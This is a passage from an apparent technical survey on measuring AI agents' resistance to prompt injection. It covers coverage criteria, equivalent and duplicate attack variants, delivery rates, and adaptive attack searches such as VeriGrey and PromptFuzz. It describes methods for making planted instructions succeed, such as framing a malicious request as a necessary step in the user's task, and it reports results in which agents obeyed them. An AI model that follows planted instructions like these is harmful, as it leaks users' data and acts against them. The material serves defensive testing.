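Operators also provide a list of cases to test, because each has a fixed set of values. Apart from rephrasing, the VATS study of poisoned error messages varied six properties with 3, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 3 values, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648 combinations. At 20 runs per combination, a single seed would need 12,960 runs.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed much of the case for it. They found that failures in the ordinary software they studied depended on only a few interacting conditions.

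The six properties have 134 pairs of values. Framing has four values and several others have three, so covering all the pairs takes at least 4 × 3 = 12 variants. Twelve are also enough:

| | Framing | Error type | Authority | Position | Urgency | Names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Command | Login | None | Start | Low | Generic |
| 2 | Command | Compliance | Moderate | Middle | Medium | Generic |
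| 3 | Command | Rate limit | High | End | High | Technical |
| 4 | Recovery step | Login | Moderate | End | Low | Technical |
| 5 | Recovery step | Compliance | High | Start | Medium | Technical |
| 6 | Recovery step | Rate limit | None | Middle | High | Generic |
| 7 | Policy | Login | High | Middle | Medium | Generic |
| 8 | Policy | Compliance | None | End | High | Technical |
| 9 | Policy | Rate limit | Moderate | Start | Low | Technical |
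| 10 | Already done | Login | Moderate | Start | High | Generic |
| 11 | Already done | Compliance | High | Middle | Low | Technical |
| 12 | Already done | Rate limit | None | End | Medium | Generic |

Changing one property of a seed at a time takes 13 variants, including the seed, and covers only 75 of the 134 pairs (56%). It never combines two changes, but Day and colleagues' most successful README attack combined two. Covering every triple of values takes at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 variants.

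The smaller set makes results harder to interpret. Any two variants in the table differ in several properties, so when one succeeds, the tester has to change its properties one at a time to find out which mattered. A third property in the same variant can also cancel a pair's usual effect, even though the pair appears in the table.

Discarding variants with an invalid value can also remove coverage of pairs that don't include that value. For example, the "already done" framing is invalid because it gives the model nothing to do. But the three variants that use it are also the only test of 11 pairs that don't involve framing, such as an expired login with high urgency. A tester should therefore check which values work before building the table from them. It is an open question whether attacks on agents depend mainly on pairs, as many software failures do.

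### A coverage report for poisoned context

None of these criteria is sufficient alone, but parts of them fit together. A coverage report for a coding agent could list four things.

| Item | When it counts as covered | Support in published work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier | The agent read or ran the planted material | Shaw's audit, which found attacks that never reached the agent; Tan and colleagues' rule that a condition must arise |
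| Task with carrier | Delivery occurred during that task | CIPR's finding that attack success varies with the task |
| Pair of operator values | A valid variant containing both reached the agent | Combinatorial testing of ordinary software; Day and colleagues' interaction |
| Tool reached | The agent attempted the attacker's action, refused it, or met a block | Kahani and Bagherzadeh's rule for restrictions |

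The individual rules have published precedents, but the combination is a proposal that has not been tested experimentally. Nobody has shown that an attack set that scores higher on this report finds more weaknesses.

Such a report for CIPR would show that the benchmark uses both of its carriers and all four of its tasks, but covers only four of the eight pairs of task and carrier, because each task has only one poisoned file. For example, CIPR never poisons a test file while the agent prepares the environment, which is one of the cases needed to separate the effect of the file from that of the task.

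The report should also give the number of runs behind each item. Huo and colleagues warn that a single run may not represent how an agent behaves in a given situation. If an attack succeeds in 10% of runs, the tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

The main objection to every criterion here is that coverage of a known space doesn't measure resistance to attacks outside it. Chen and colleagues accept that the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded, so they measure completeness only relative to an existing benchmark. They plot how many uncovered cases appear as they generate more, which shows whether their own generator is still finding new ones. Chao1 has a similar limit, since it estimates the number of unseen paths from the runs a tester has made, and an attacker can create conditions unlike any in those runs.

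Such a list of carriers has already become incomplete once, when agents became able to load skills. Before then, a tester could have covered all seven existing carriers, from instruction files to error messages, and correctly reported 100% coverage. The same tests would now cover seven of eight, and the tester could not have predicted the eighth from the original score.

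## Variants that test nothing

Some context variants could not harm any agent, so withstanding them is not evidence of resistance. They correspond to equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant or every harmless variant, so a tester cannot be sure of removing them all before computing a score.

The obstacle is the halting problem. Suppose a mutation tool changes the last line of this function:

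```python
def f(x):
    run(other_program)
    return x        # the mutant returns x + 1
```

If `other_program` eventually finishes, the mutant returns a different answer from the original. If it runs forever, neither version returns anything and the mutant is equivalent. An algorithm that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing* (Budd and Angluin, 1982) showed that an algorithm for deciding whether two programs are equivalent would provide one for generating adequate tests, and vice versa, but that in general neither exists. Individual cases can still be easy, like the mutant of `larger` with `>=` in place of `>`.

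Planted code has the same problem, because a script might send out a password only after `other_program` finishes. For planted instructions, a variant is more usefully defined as equivalent if an agent that followed the planted text exactly, in the test environment, would not reach the malicious goal. Requiring that the variant fail against every possible agent is less useful, because an agent that published every password it found would reach the goal whatever the planted text said.

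### Four kinds of wasted variant

| Case | Example | What the run shows if the attack fails | What the tester can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost goal | A rewrite drops the address to which the agent should send a file | Nothing about resistance | Exclude the variant |
| Impossible goal | The text asks for an email, but the container has no email tool | Nothing about resistance | Repair the environment or exclude the variant |
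| No delivery | The agent never opens the poisoned README | This agent did not reach the material during this task | Keep the run and record that delivery did not occur |
| Duplicate | Two variants differ only in a comma | The same as the other copy shows | Count the two as one |

A variant is equivalent only if its goal has been lost or is impossible to achieve. Unreached material doesn't make a variant equivalent, because another agent may open that material first. Nor does duplication, because a duplicate can be an effective attack that the tester has already counted.

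An attack can be a valid test even if the agent has no means of carrying it out. Suppose an attack that relies on sending email fails because the product's developer deliberately gave the agent no email tool. That choice protects real users, so it should count in the product's favour. The failure is an artefact of the test only if the tool is missing because the tester forgot to install it in the container.

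*SearchInject* (2026) shows how hard it is to test a defence without attacks known to work. It tested a filter for search results on 104 planted instructions. The filter cut the number that appeared among the top five results given to the model from 104 to 21. But even without the filter, neither of the study's two small models was confirmed to have carried out any of the instructions, so there were no confirmed successes for the filter to prevent. Five answers that at first looked like successes lacked the cipher that the planted text had asked for, perhaps because the models could not produce it. Four other instructions described their cipher too vaguely to tell whether an answer complied.

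A stronger model might have decoded the ciphers, so these variants are not necessarily equivalent. The study can only show that the filter keeps planted text away from the model, not that it reduces successful attacks.

### How the denominator changes the result

Suppose a tester runs 200 variants, 80 of which are equivalent, and 30 attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 30/200 = 15% if the tester counts every variant and 30/120 = 25% if the tester excludes the equivalent ones. Excluding them lowers the resistance score from 85% to 75%, although the agent's behavior is the same.

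Equivalent variants can also distort a comparison of operators. Suppose a fixed rule and a language model each produce 100 variants, and the rule breaks 10 of its variants while the model breaks 40. If 20% of the working variants succeed in both groups, the tester sees 18 successes for the rule and 12 for the model. The model's rewrites look a third less effective only because more of them are broken.

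Missing deliveries raise a different question, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it reads. Consider two agents that face the same 200 valid variants:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants delivered | 50 | 160 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 32 |
| Success rate over all variants | 10% | 16% |
| Success rate after delivery | 40% | 20% |

The rate over all variants measures how often planted material would cause harm if the agent did this set of tasks. The rate after delivery measures how often the agent gives in once it has read or run the material. If no attack succeeds without delivery, the first rate equals the delivery rate times the second rate. For agent A, that is 25% × 40% = 10%.

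Agent A is safer on these tasks, but mainly because it encounters less of the planted text. A new task that leads it to open more files could remove that advantage. The 40% is more useful to a developer who wants to improve how the model treats planted text, and the 10% is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the agent for these tasks.

The second comparison can still mislead because the two agents did not receive the same attacks. Agent B might have received all 50 variants that reached agent A and also given in to 20 of them, but given in to only 12 of the other 110. Its total would still be 32 out of 160, but the agents would be equally vulnerable to the attacks they both received. The tester can compare the agents only on variants that reached both, or insert the material into a tool reply that both are certain to read.

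The gap between the two rates can be large. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) recorded whether planted instructions reached the agent in 33,814 runs, and they did in 53.4% of them. The intended failure occurred in 20.4% of the runs where the agent had read the text and 0.2% of the others, or about 11% overall. The 0.2% is a useful check on the verdict, because a high rate without delivery would mean that the supposed failure often happens for other reasons. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) also reports results both over all runs and over those in which a search returned the altered page.

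Recording delivery can also explain why one kind of attack works better than another. In Rashidi's comparison of framings, GPT-4o-mini encountered the planted text in 90% to 95% of runs under every framing, but it resisted in anywhere from 21% to 72% of those runs, depending on the framing. The framing therefore affected how the model responded to the text rather than its chance of seeing it. Claude Haiku resisted all 11 times it encountered the text, but with so few encounters, the true success rate of attacks on it could still be as high as 24%.

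### Whether evidence arrived in time

An agent may also receive information that would have helped it resist, but too late to use it. In SSCBench, the study of false tool results in customer-service tasks, He and colleagues measured this with four fault operators and 1,191 faulted runs. For each fault, they defined what would count as counterevidence, which is information visible to the agent that contradicts the false result. Counterevidence must concern the same booking or order, come from a source at least as authoritative, and be enough to contradict the result without knowledge that only the tester has.

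They then found where the agent first used the disputed fact, in a message or a tool call. An agent adopts a fault if it treats the false information as true. The table covers the first run of each case, and the adoption column leaves out a few control cases.

| Operator | False information | Evidence before first use | Only afterwards | Never | Runs that adopted the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
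| ReturnDate | A return date that is too early | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | The wrong type of payment | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | A report that a booking change succeeded when it did not | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

For ReturnDate and PaySource, the contradiction came in the same reply as the false information. For WriteEffect, the agent had to look at the booking again to see it. Of the 101 runs that adopted this fault, 44 received counterevidence, but only 17 received it before the first use. The 72% adoption rate is therefore a poor measure of whether agents ignore contrary evidence. Agents adopted the fault in 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where counterevidence arrived before the first use, and in all 84 runs where it arrived later or never.

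The agents' checking habits explain much of this. The model deepseek-v4-pro adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs and never looked at the booking again, while gpt-5.6-luna checked the booking first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false report once. In a separate test, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. The number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. Because the agents chose when to check, He and colleagues treat the differences between early, late and missing evidence as descriptive rather than causal.

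An agent needs less evidence to reject a planted instruction than to detect false data. It can't tell that a booking change failed until it checks, but it can refuse a planted order to email a private file as soon as it reads the order, because the user never asked for that. Obeying is a failure even if no further evidence arrives. When the evidence arrives matters more if the planted text relies on a claim the agent could check, such as that the user has already approved the step.

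The order of events matters for both poisoned text and planted code. A poisoned README can't have caused an action that the agent took before opening it. With planted code, the tester can also record whether the agent opened the file before running it. An agent that reads a malicious test and then runs it has either failed to recognise the danger or ignored it, whereas one that runs the whole test suite immediately has had no chance to recognise it. The attack succeeds in both cases, but only the first is evidence of how well the agent recognises malicious code.

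### Finding where an attack stopped

An attack can fail at several points after delivery. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates these points for web agents, which operate websites for their users. Its benchmark, REEF, contains 8,316 cases on nine simulated websites. The page-based attacks can have two steps. The agent first sees a planted link or button. If the agent clicks it, another page opens with more planted text, which contains instructions to take the malicious action.

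If an attack fails, the software determines where it failed, and ANGLER, an automatic attack generator, revises it accordingly. If the agent never encountered the first element, ANGLER changes the placement or timing. If the agent encountered it but did not click, ANGLER changes the wording or appearance. If the agent clicked but did not complete the rest, ANGLER changes the later instructions. ANGLER achieved an average success rate of 20.4%, compared with 15.2% for attacks chosen at random from the valid candidates.

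Agents clicked on pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attack reached its malicious goal in only 17.1%. On average, GPT-4o clicked on the planted elements in 74.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. The two newer models rarely reached the second step by clicking, so their low click rates are weak evidence of how they would have treated the text there. Attacks added to the user's own request still succeeded against both about a third of the time.

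Huang and colleagues also distinguish an attack that never succeeds from one whose effect is gone by the end of the run, as when an agent changes an account setting and then changes it back. That distinction is reasonable for a setting, but a coding agent that has sent a password to an attacker can't undo the leak. If an attack's effect can't be undone, success at any point in the run should count.

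A tester could sort failed attacks on a coding agent in a similar way:

| Last stage reached | Possible explanations | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material planted but not delivered | The task did not lead the agent to it | Insert the material into a reply that the agent will read |
| Delivered, but no attempt | The agent resisted, or the text has lost its goal | Try the variant on a deliberately weak agent |
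| Attempted, but blocked | The harness stopped the action | Credit the harness with the protection |
| Attempted, but no effect | The environment lacks something, or the agent made a mistake | Carry out the requested action by hand |

In many runs, the agent can receive the planted content without attempting the attack. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) recorded full success in 5.6% of 14,560 runs, partial success in 2.0% and explicit refusal in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the run met neither success criterion. A refusal suggests that the model treated the text as a request, so the attack's goal was probably still recognisable. The 21.6% are harder to interpret, because an agent that ignores a working attack without refusing it leaves much the same record as one that reads harmless text.

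### Showing that a variant can work

Planted code is the easiest to check. The tester runs it alone in a fresh copy of the container and sees whether the secret reaches the mock server. The check needs the same permissions and starting files as the agent, since a script that works for an administrator may fail in the agent's account.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, applied a stricter version to whole repositories. Their system, also called AgentXploit, looks for security holes in AI agents' software and then tries to exploit them. To test whether it relied on superficial clues, they rewrote the code surrounding 20 known vulnerabilities, renaming functions and variables, deleting comments and moving files while keeping the vulnerable behaviour. Each transformed repository had to start, pass a brief test of its basic functions, and produce the same verdict as the original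 when they ran the known exploit.

AgentXploit found the vulnerable path in 71.7% of runs before the changes and 68.3% afterwards. In 60 matched pairs of runs, it succeeded both times in 39, only before in four, and only afterwards in two, and it failed both times in 15. The small drop could easily be due to chance. Liang and colleagues confirmed that the known exploit still worked on every transformed repository, so none of the failures came from a change that had accidentally removed the vulnerability. A tester who plants code in a repository can use the same three checks, running the project's ordinary tests to confirm that the user's task is still possible.

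The tester can check that a planted instruction is possible to follow by carrying it out by hand with the agent's tools and permissions. If the instruction is to upload a file, the tester uploads it. If nothing reaches the mock server, the environment needs repair.

A lost goal is harder to detect, because someone has to interpret the text. A deliberately weak reference agent can do this. It has the same tools and environment as the agent under test, but no defences and a prompt to follow any instructions it finds. If the planted text causes the attack to succeed against the reference agent even once, the variant can work.

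The reference agent also needs runs without any planted text, in case it leaks secrets anyway. Its prompt should not mention the original attack, or it might fill in an address that the rewrite had dropped. It also needs several attempts at each text, since five runs give a 97% chance of at least one success if it follows that text half the time.

A variant's failure against the weak agent proves much less than its success, because the model may have been unable to read a garbled sentence or complete a difficult step. He et al. follow a similar rule for SSCBench, admitting a fault only after recording a sequence of ordinary steps that reveals the counterevidence in time. If they find no such sequence, they treat the case as unresolved rather than concluding that none exists.

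### Language models as equivalence judges

A language model can estimate whether each variant keeps the malicious goal. Most evidence on such judges comes from program mutants. The judges' errors are measured by precision (the share of mutants judged equivalent that really are) and recall (the share of equivalent mutants that the judge finds).

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that creates mutants resembling privacy bugs and writes tests to catch them. A judge based on Llama 3.1 removes mutants it considers equivalent. In a sample of 381 mutants, people found 137 equivalent. The judge's precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.47, with "unsure" counted as "equivalent".

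In 93 of the 381, the only change was an added comment, often describing a bug the code did not contain. Such comments could lead the judge to classify the program as changed. Removing added comments and discarding identical programs before consulting the judge raised precision to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. Foster and colleagues attribute these scores to the fact that most of the mutants either obviously changed the program or obviously left it alone, rather than to the model having an excellent understanding of programs.

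The effect on a security score could be substantial. The earlier example of 200 variants, with 80 equivalents and 30 successful attacks, can illustrate this if we assume the judge performs as well on attacks as on Meta's mutants. Every successful variant stays in the set, because its success proves that it works.

| Filter | Equivalent variants removed | Valid variants removed | Attack success rate |
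| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Judge alone | 38 | 10 | 20% |
| Judge after simple preprocessing | 77 | 4 | 25% |
| Perfect filter | 80 | 0 | 25% |

The judge alone corrects only about half of the distortion. Foster and colleagues can tolerate low recall because it only wastes computing time. Their engineers review the tests and never have to inspect an equivalent mutant. A developer who only wants to find successful attacks can also ignore equivalent variants, but they distort a reported resistance score.

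Shu and colleagues compared judges on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants. They averaged precision and recall over the equivalent and non-equivalent classes, so a judge that always gives the same answer has a recall of 50%.

| Judge | Language | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniXCoder, trained for the task | Java | 94.33% | 81.81% |
| CodeT5+, trained for the task | C | 90.88% | 92.30% |
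| GPT-4, given only instructions | Java | 67.42% | 53.76% |

The GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so a general model may judge better than these figures suggest. The figures also show the value of labelled examples, since UniXCoder has only 110 million parameters but did much better after training on about half of the mutants. However, the training and test mutants came from the same programs, so the results may overstate how well the trained judges would do on unfamiliar code.

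Attack variants pose an additional risk because the judge has to read text written to manipulate a model. The planted text might contain a claim that it is harmless or instructions for how the judge should answer. Ordinary code should therefore check as much as possible, such as whether the required file name and address are still there, and leave the rest to the judge.

Votes from several judges can be combined with a test result. In *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which strengthens the tests in benchmarks for coding agents, three models vote on whether an altered solution is equivalent to the correct one. If they call it equivalent but a test rejects it, the software loosens the test. If they call it different but every test accepts it, the software writes a new test. A wrong vote could weaken a good test. With attack variants, it would be safer to have a person review disagreements.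 For instance, if a variant that the judges call equivalent succeeds against the reference agent, the judges are wrong.

### Duplicates and subsumption

Duplicates give one attack too much weight. If 20 of the 30 successful attacks in the earlier example are copies of one another, only 11 distinct attacks have succeeded. Counting the copies once lowers the success rate from 30/120 = 25% to 11/101 = 11%. Copies of an attack that the agent withstands would instead make the agent look more resistant than it is. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes the same error in program testing, where duplicate mutants inflate the score if a test kills them and make the remaining work look larger if no test does.

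Duplicates are probably more common when a language model writes the variants. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that 7.8% of GPT-4o's mutants were duplicates, compared with none from Major, a rule-based tool. The shares of equivalent mutants were closer, at 3.1% for GPT-4o and 2.0% for Major.

Comparing text finds exact copies, but differently worded variants may also test almost the same thing. Mutation testing handles this with subsumption, which *Cerebro* (2021) defines only for mutants that some test can kill. One such mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. If the score counts only mutants that no other mutant subsumes, a suite that kills the first gains no further credit for killing the second.

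For context variants, agents can take the place of tests. One variant subsumes another if at least one agent withstands the first and every agent that does so also withstands the second. Adapting the example in *Cerebro* gives these results:

| Agent | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Score on all three | Score without variant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Withstood | Withstood | Attack succeeded | 67% | 50% |
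| Q | Attack succeeded | Withstood | Attack succeeded | 33% | 0% |
| R | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Withstood | 33% | 50% |

Variant 1 subsumes variant 2, because P is the only agent that withstands variant 1 and it also withstands variant 2. Without variant 2, P loses its lead over R, which had the same score as Q. But removing variant 2 hides Q's ability to withstand something, so a tester may prefer to report scores both with and without it.

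The correction has affected conclusions in ordinary mutation testing. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) says researchers knew of redundant mutants from the method's early days but recognised the harm only much later. Papadakis and colleagues then showed in a large study that subsumed mutants inflate scores. Kurtz and colleagues removed redundant mutants from the score and found that strategies for choosing a small set of mutants then performed poorly.

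*Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) points out that finding subsumption exactly requires running every mutant against every test, which defeats the purpose of reducing the work. Even then, the result holds only for those tests. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) calls this dynamic subsumption, as opposed to true subsumption, which must hold for every possible input.

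The difference is especially important for agents, because testers usually compare only a few. Suppose two unrelated variants each have an even chance of succeeding against each agent. The first has a 30% chance of appearing to subsume the second when three agents are tested, and a chance below 6% when ten are. Random variation between runs can also create or hide apparent subsumption, so a tester should not delete a variant based on a handful of single runs.

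### Variants that every agent withstands

A variant may fail against every agent because it is equivalent or because it is a weak but genuine attack. If it keeps failing, more runs with the same agents can't settle which. An attack with a 1% success rate would often fail 50 times in a row.

Program testers face a similar uncertainty about surviving mutants. Wang, Chen and colleagues sort the non-equivalent ones by whether the changed code never ran, ran without effect, or had an effect that no test noticed. The corresponding checks for an attack are whether it was delivered, whether it changed the agent's plan or actions, and whether that change could have achieved the malicious goal. If several agents try to carry out the instruction but an approval step stops them all, the variant is not equivalent.

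Excluding every variant that all agents withstand would hide real progress. If developers trained every model to reject a once-effective attack, that attack would no longer count towards the score, and testers might not notice if a model later lost the defence. But including every such variant would let a tester raise all the scores by adding meaningless text.

The tester can instead sort the variants into three groups. Suppose that, of 200 variants, 110 have succeeded against the agent under test or the weak reference agent, 50 have been shown to be broken, and 40 are unresolved. If 30 succeeded against the agent under test, the attack success rate is 27% (30/110) if all the unresolved variants are equivalent and 20% (30/150) if all are valid. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the unresolved variants.

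Those cases are worth retrying on new models. A more capable model may understand an encoded instruction or complete a step that earlier models could not, and a single success would move the variant into the valid group.

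## Searches that adapt the variants to the agent

A fixed set tests every agent with the same variants, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails can look at what happened and change the text. A search imitates this by running the agent on several variants, keeping those that came closest to succeeding, changing them and running the agent again. VATS, the study of poisoned error messages, used a simple version of this, building each generation from the three best variants of the previous one.

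Many such searches use techniques from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many altered inputs. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A greybox fuzzer also records information about each run, usually which branches of the code the program executed. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes, even if it hasn't caused a failure.

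### VeriGrey's loop

Because branch coverage reveals little about an agent, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, use the sequence of tool calls instead. Their search starts with an agent, one user task and a list of malicious goals. In outline, it works like this:

```python
finds = []
seeds = [template(goal) for goal in goals]
seen = {run(agent, task, s) for s in seeds}    # tool sequences
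while runs_left():
    seed = choose(seeds, seen)
    for _ in range(offspring(seed)):
        variant = rewrite(seed, task)
        sequence = run(agent, task, variant)
        if goal_reached():
            finds.append(variant)
        elif sequence not in seen:
            seeds.append(variant)
            seen.add(sequence)
```

The search creates its first seeds by inserting each goal into a standard template. It then favours seeds that led to new behaviour. A seed gets one offspring for a tool the agent had not used before, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new whole sequence of tools.

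A language model rewrites the failed text using the tool calls that followed it and the user's task. It presents the malicious request as a necessary step in that task. A variant that reaches its goal counts as a success. The search adds failed variants to the seeds if they produce a new sequence of tool calls, and discards the rest.

The tool sequence is useful because an agent can accept an attack but fail to carry it out. For example, it may try to send a file with a tool that can't reach the network. A check for success alone would not distinguish that run from one in which the agent ignored the text.

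Zhang and colleagues record the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name, so opening a different file counts as new behaviour. This avoids the weakness of path coverage, but variants could pass the test for new behaviour too easily when the target is a coding agent, because coding agents write their own shell commands and can word the same action differently. A variant can also pass without bringing the agent closer to the goal, for example by leading it to open three more harmless files.

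### Where the 33% comes from

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with up to 100 agent runs per task. Each task had 8.7 malicious goals on average, and the score is the share of goals reached at least once. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey scored 70.7% and a black-box baseline scored 37.7%. The "33% additional efficacy" in the abstract is this gain of 33 percentage points, and it means VeriGrey reached 88% more goals than the baseline. The gain was 14.1 points with Qwen-3 235B and 10.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

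The baseline lacked more than the feedback from tool calls. It also rewrote texts without linking them to the user's task. Zhang and colleagues switched off each feature separately, again with GPT-4.1, which completes this table:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rewriting | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Rewriting that links the request to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

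Feedback adds 6 to 11 points, and the link to the user's task adds 22 to 27. Most of the gain comes from a better operator, which requires the user's task but not the agent's reactions. A tester could use the same operator to write a fixed set of variants. Feedback matters more for the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, many of which take several steps. Without feedback, the score on those goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

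The link has a large effect compared with the sentence Wu and Lim tested, which claimed a relation to the task and changed almost nothing. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ and VeriGrey makes the request look necessary, while Wu and Lim's sentence only called the planted text related.

A stronger search can change which defence looks best. Zhang and colleagues added four defences to the agent on about a third of the tasks:

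| Defence | Goals reached by the baseline | Goals reached by VeriGrey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool output as data | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an attack | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Against VeriGrey, repeating the request does almost nothing and limiting the tools works best. A developer who tested only with the baseline would instead conclude that repeating the request stops more than half of the attacks and that the classifier is the best choice. The classifier lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 85.0% to 50.4% when there was no attack.

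### A coding agent as the target

Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini CLI, with every action allowed without human approval. The user asked it to fix a bug and then run a security scan, and the attacker controlled the scanning tool. The test covered ten malicious goals in two groups of five, with 50 runs for each group. VeriGrey reached nine goals and the baseline reached six. The three extra goals all required the agent to act outside the project's folder.

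For one of these goals, the agent twice accepted the planted request but failed to carry it out. Each attempt used a new command, and a later variant succeeded. Feedback from tool calls is meant to capture this kind of progress.

The evidence for a difference on this agent is weak. VeriGrey reached three goals that the baseline missed, and the baseline reached none that VeriGrey missed (p = 0.25 in an exact paired test). Luck clearly plays some part, because the baseline reached one of the goals it had missed after Zhang and colleagues added a defence. All the runs also used the same bug.

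### An earlier search and an evolutionary one

*PromptFuzz* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied fuzzing to prompt injection before coding agents were common. It targeted GPT-3.5 without tools, protected by defence prompts that players had written for an online game. The number of these defences that a text beats gives the search a graded measure of progress.

PromptFuzz starts with a small trial of every rewriting rule on each of 80 human-written seeds. It then concentrates on the seeds and rules that did best. It tests each new text against up to 150 defences, stopping early if the text falls too far behind the best so far.

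In the task of extracting a secret, the best single text beat 20.7% of the defences before the search and 64.9% afterwards. The gain is smaller if a defence counts as beaten when any of the texts beats it. By that measure, the 80 seeds already beat 74.7% of the defences, and the search raised this to 92.9%. Yu and colleagues report the best text's result on the same defences that the search used to choose it, so that text might do worse against new ones.

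Some of the best texts descended from seeds that had hardly worked, so a tester who discards weak variants from a fixed set may lose useful starting points. After Yu and colleagues trained the model to resist injections, the best seed beat fewer than 5% of the defences, but a new search found texts that together beat more than 40%.

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) uses an evolutionary search over a collection of more than 128,000 attack prompts. Language models score each response from 0 to 100 for severity. If the score is below 50, the search usually moves to a different part of the collection. If it is from 50 to 80, the search tries similar prompts, and if it is higher, the search transforms the prompt more aggressively. New prompts are added to the collection. The system also sends harmless requests, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

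On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full search had an average score of 79.8, compared with 54.8 for transformation alone and 42.9 for exploration alone. Pai and colleagues conclude that the parts work best together, but each average comes from one run of ten steps. Comparing averages also puts exploration at a disadvantage, because it has to try prompts that may fail. Exploration alone did reach the maximum score once, which would have been enough for a tester who only wanted to know whether a severe failure existed. Pai and colleagues describe the scores as relative and do not offer them for ranking models.

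### What a search result measures

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however long it took to find. The share of goals a search reaches is a lower bound on the share that some attack could reach, and the gap between the two depends on the search.

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) show how widely results can vary between attacks on the same model. They attacked Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user task and malicious goal. Their own search, AutoPI, can either refine a fixed template or try every technique in a published catalogue and refine those that fail. They also ran PIMiner, the system from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, a language model trained to attack other models.

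| Attack on the same model | Attempts per pair | Pairs with a successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo's fixed template | 1 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | up to 529 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | up to 100 | 65.4% |
| AutoPI, refining the template | up to 529 | 67.0% |
| Climbing the Hill | up to 100 | 87.4% |

A report could give any of the last four figures as the model's attack success rate under adaptive testing. To compare two agents, a tester has to hold at least three things fixed.

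A larger budget of attempts can raise the number of goals a search reaches but can't lower it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. Comparing searches by number of attempts is not always fair, because some use more computing per attempt. With training included, a PIMiner attempt takes about 24 times as much computing as an AutoPI attempt, so Damianakis and Psounis base their main comparison on equal amounts of computing.

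**The attacking model.** In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, each model wrote the attacks against itself. VeriGrey reached 47.4% of the goals with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81.7% with Qwen-3, but Gemini's lower figure may be due to better resistance or weaker attacks. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this ambiguity by using one model to write the attacks on every target. Even then, a trained attacker may not test all agents equally hard. *Agent Against Agent* notes that such attackers often transfer poorly to models they did not train against.

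AutoPI moves on after its first success on a pair, which saves runs but leaves other weaknesses unexplored. A higher success rate can also come from a narrower search. Of AutoPI's two strategies, refining the template succeeded on more pairs but used only 20 of the catalogue's 34 techniques, while the broader strategy succeeded with 31.

A search that finds nothing is particularly hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, reports an adaptive attack whose search scored zero against most of the defended models and so had nothing to improve on. The paper rightly warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A tester can check the search by running it against an agent mutant with a defence removed. If it finds nothing there either, its failure against the intact agent is weak evidence of robustness.

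Searches can also overstate how dependable an attack is. If a search tries 100 variants that each have a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed, but that variant would usually fail if repeated. Its success reveals a real weakness, but only fresh runs can show how often the variant works.

### The evidence for adaptive testing

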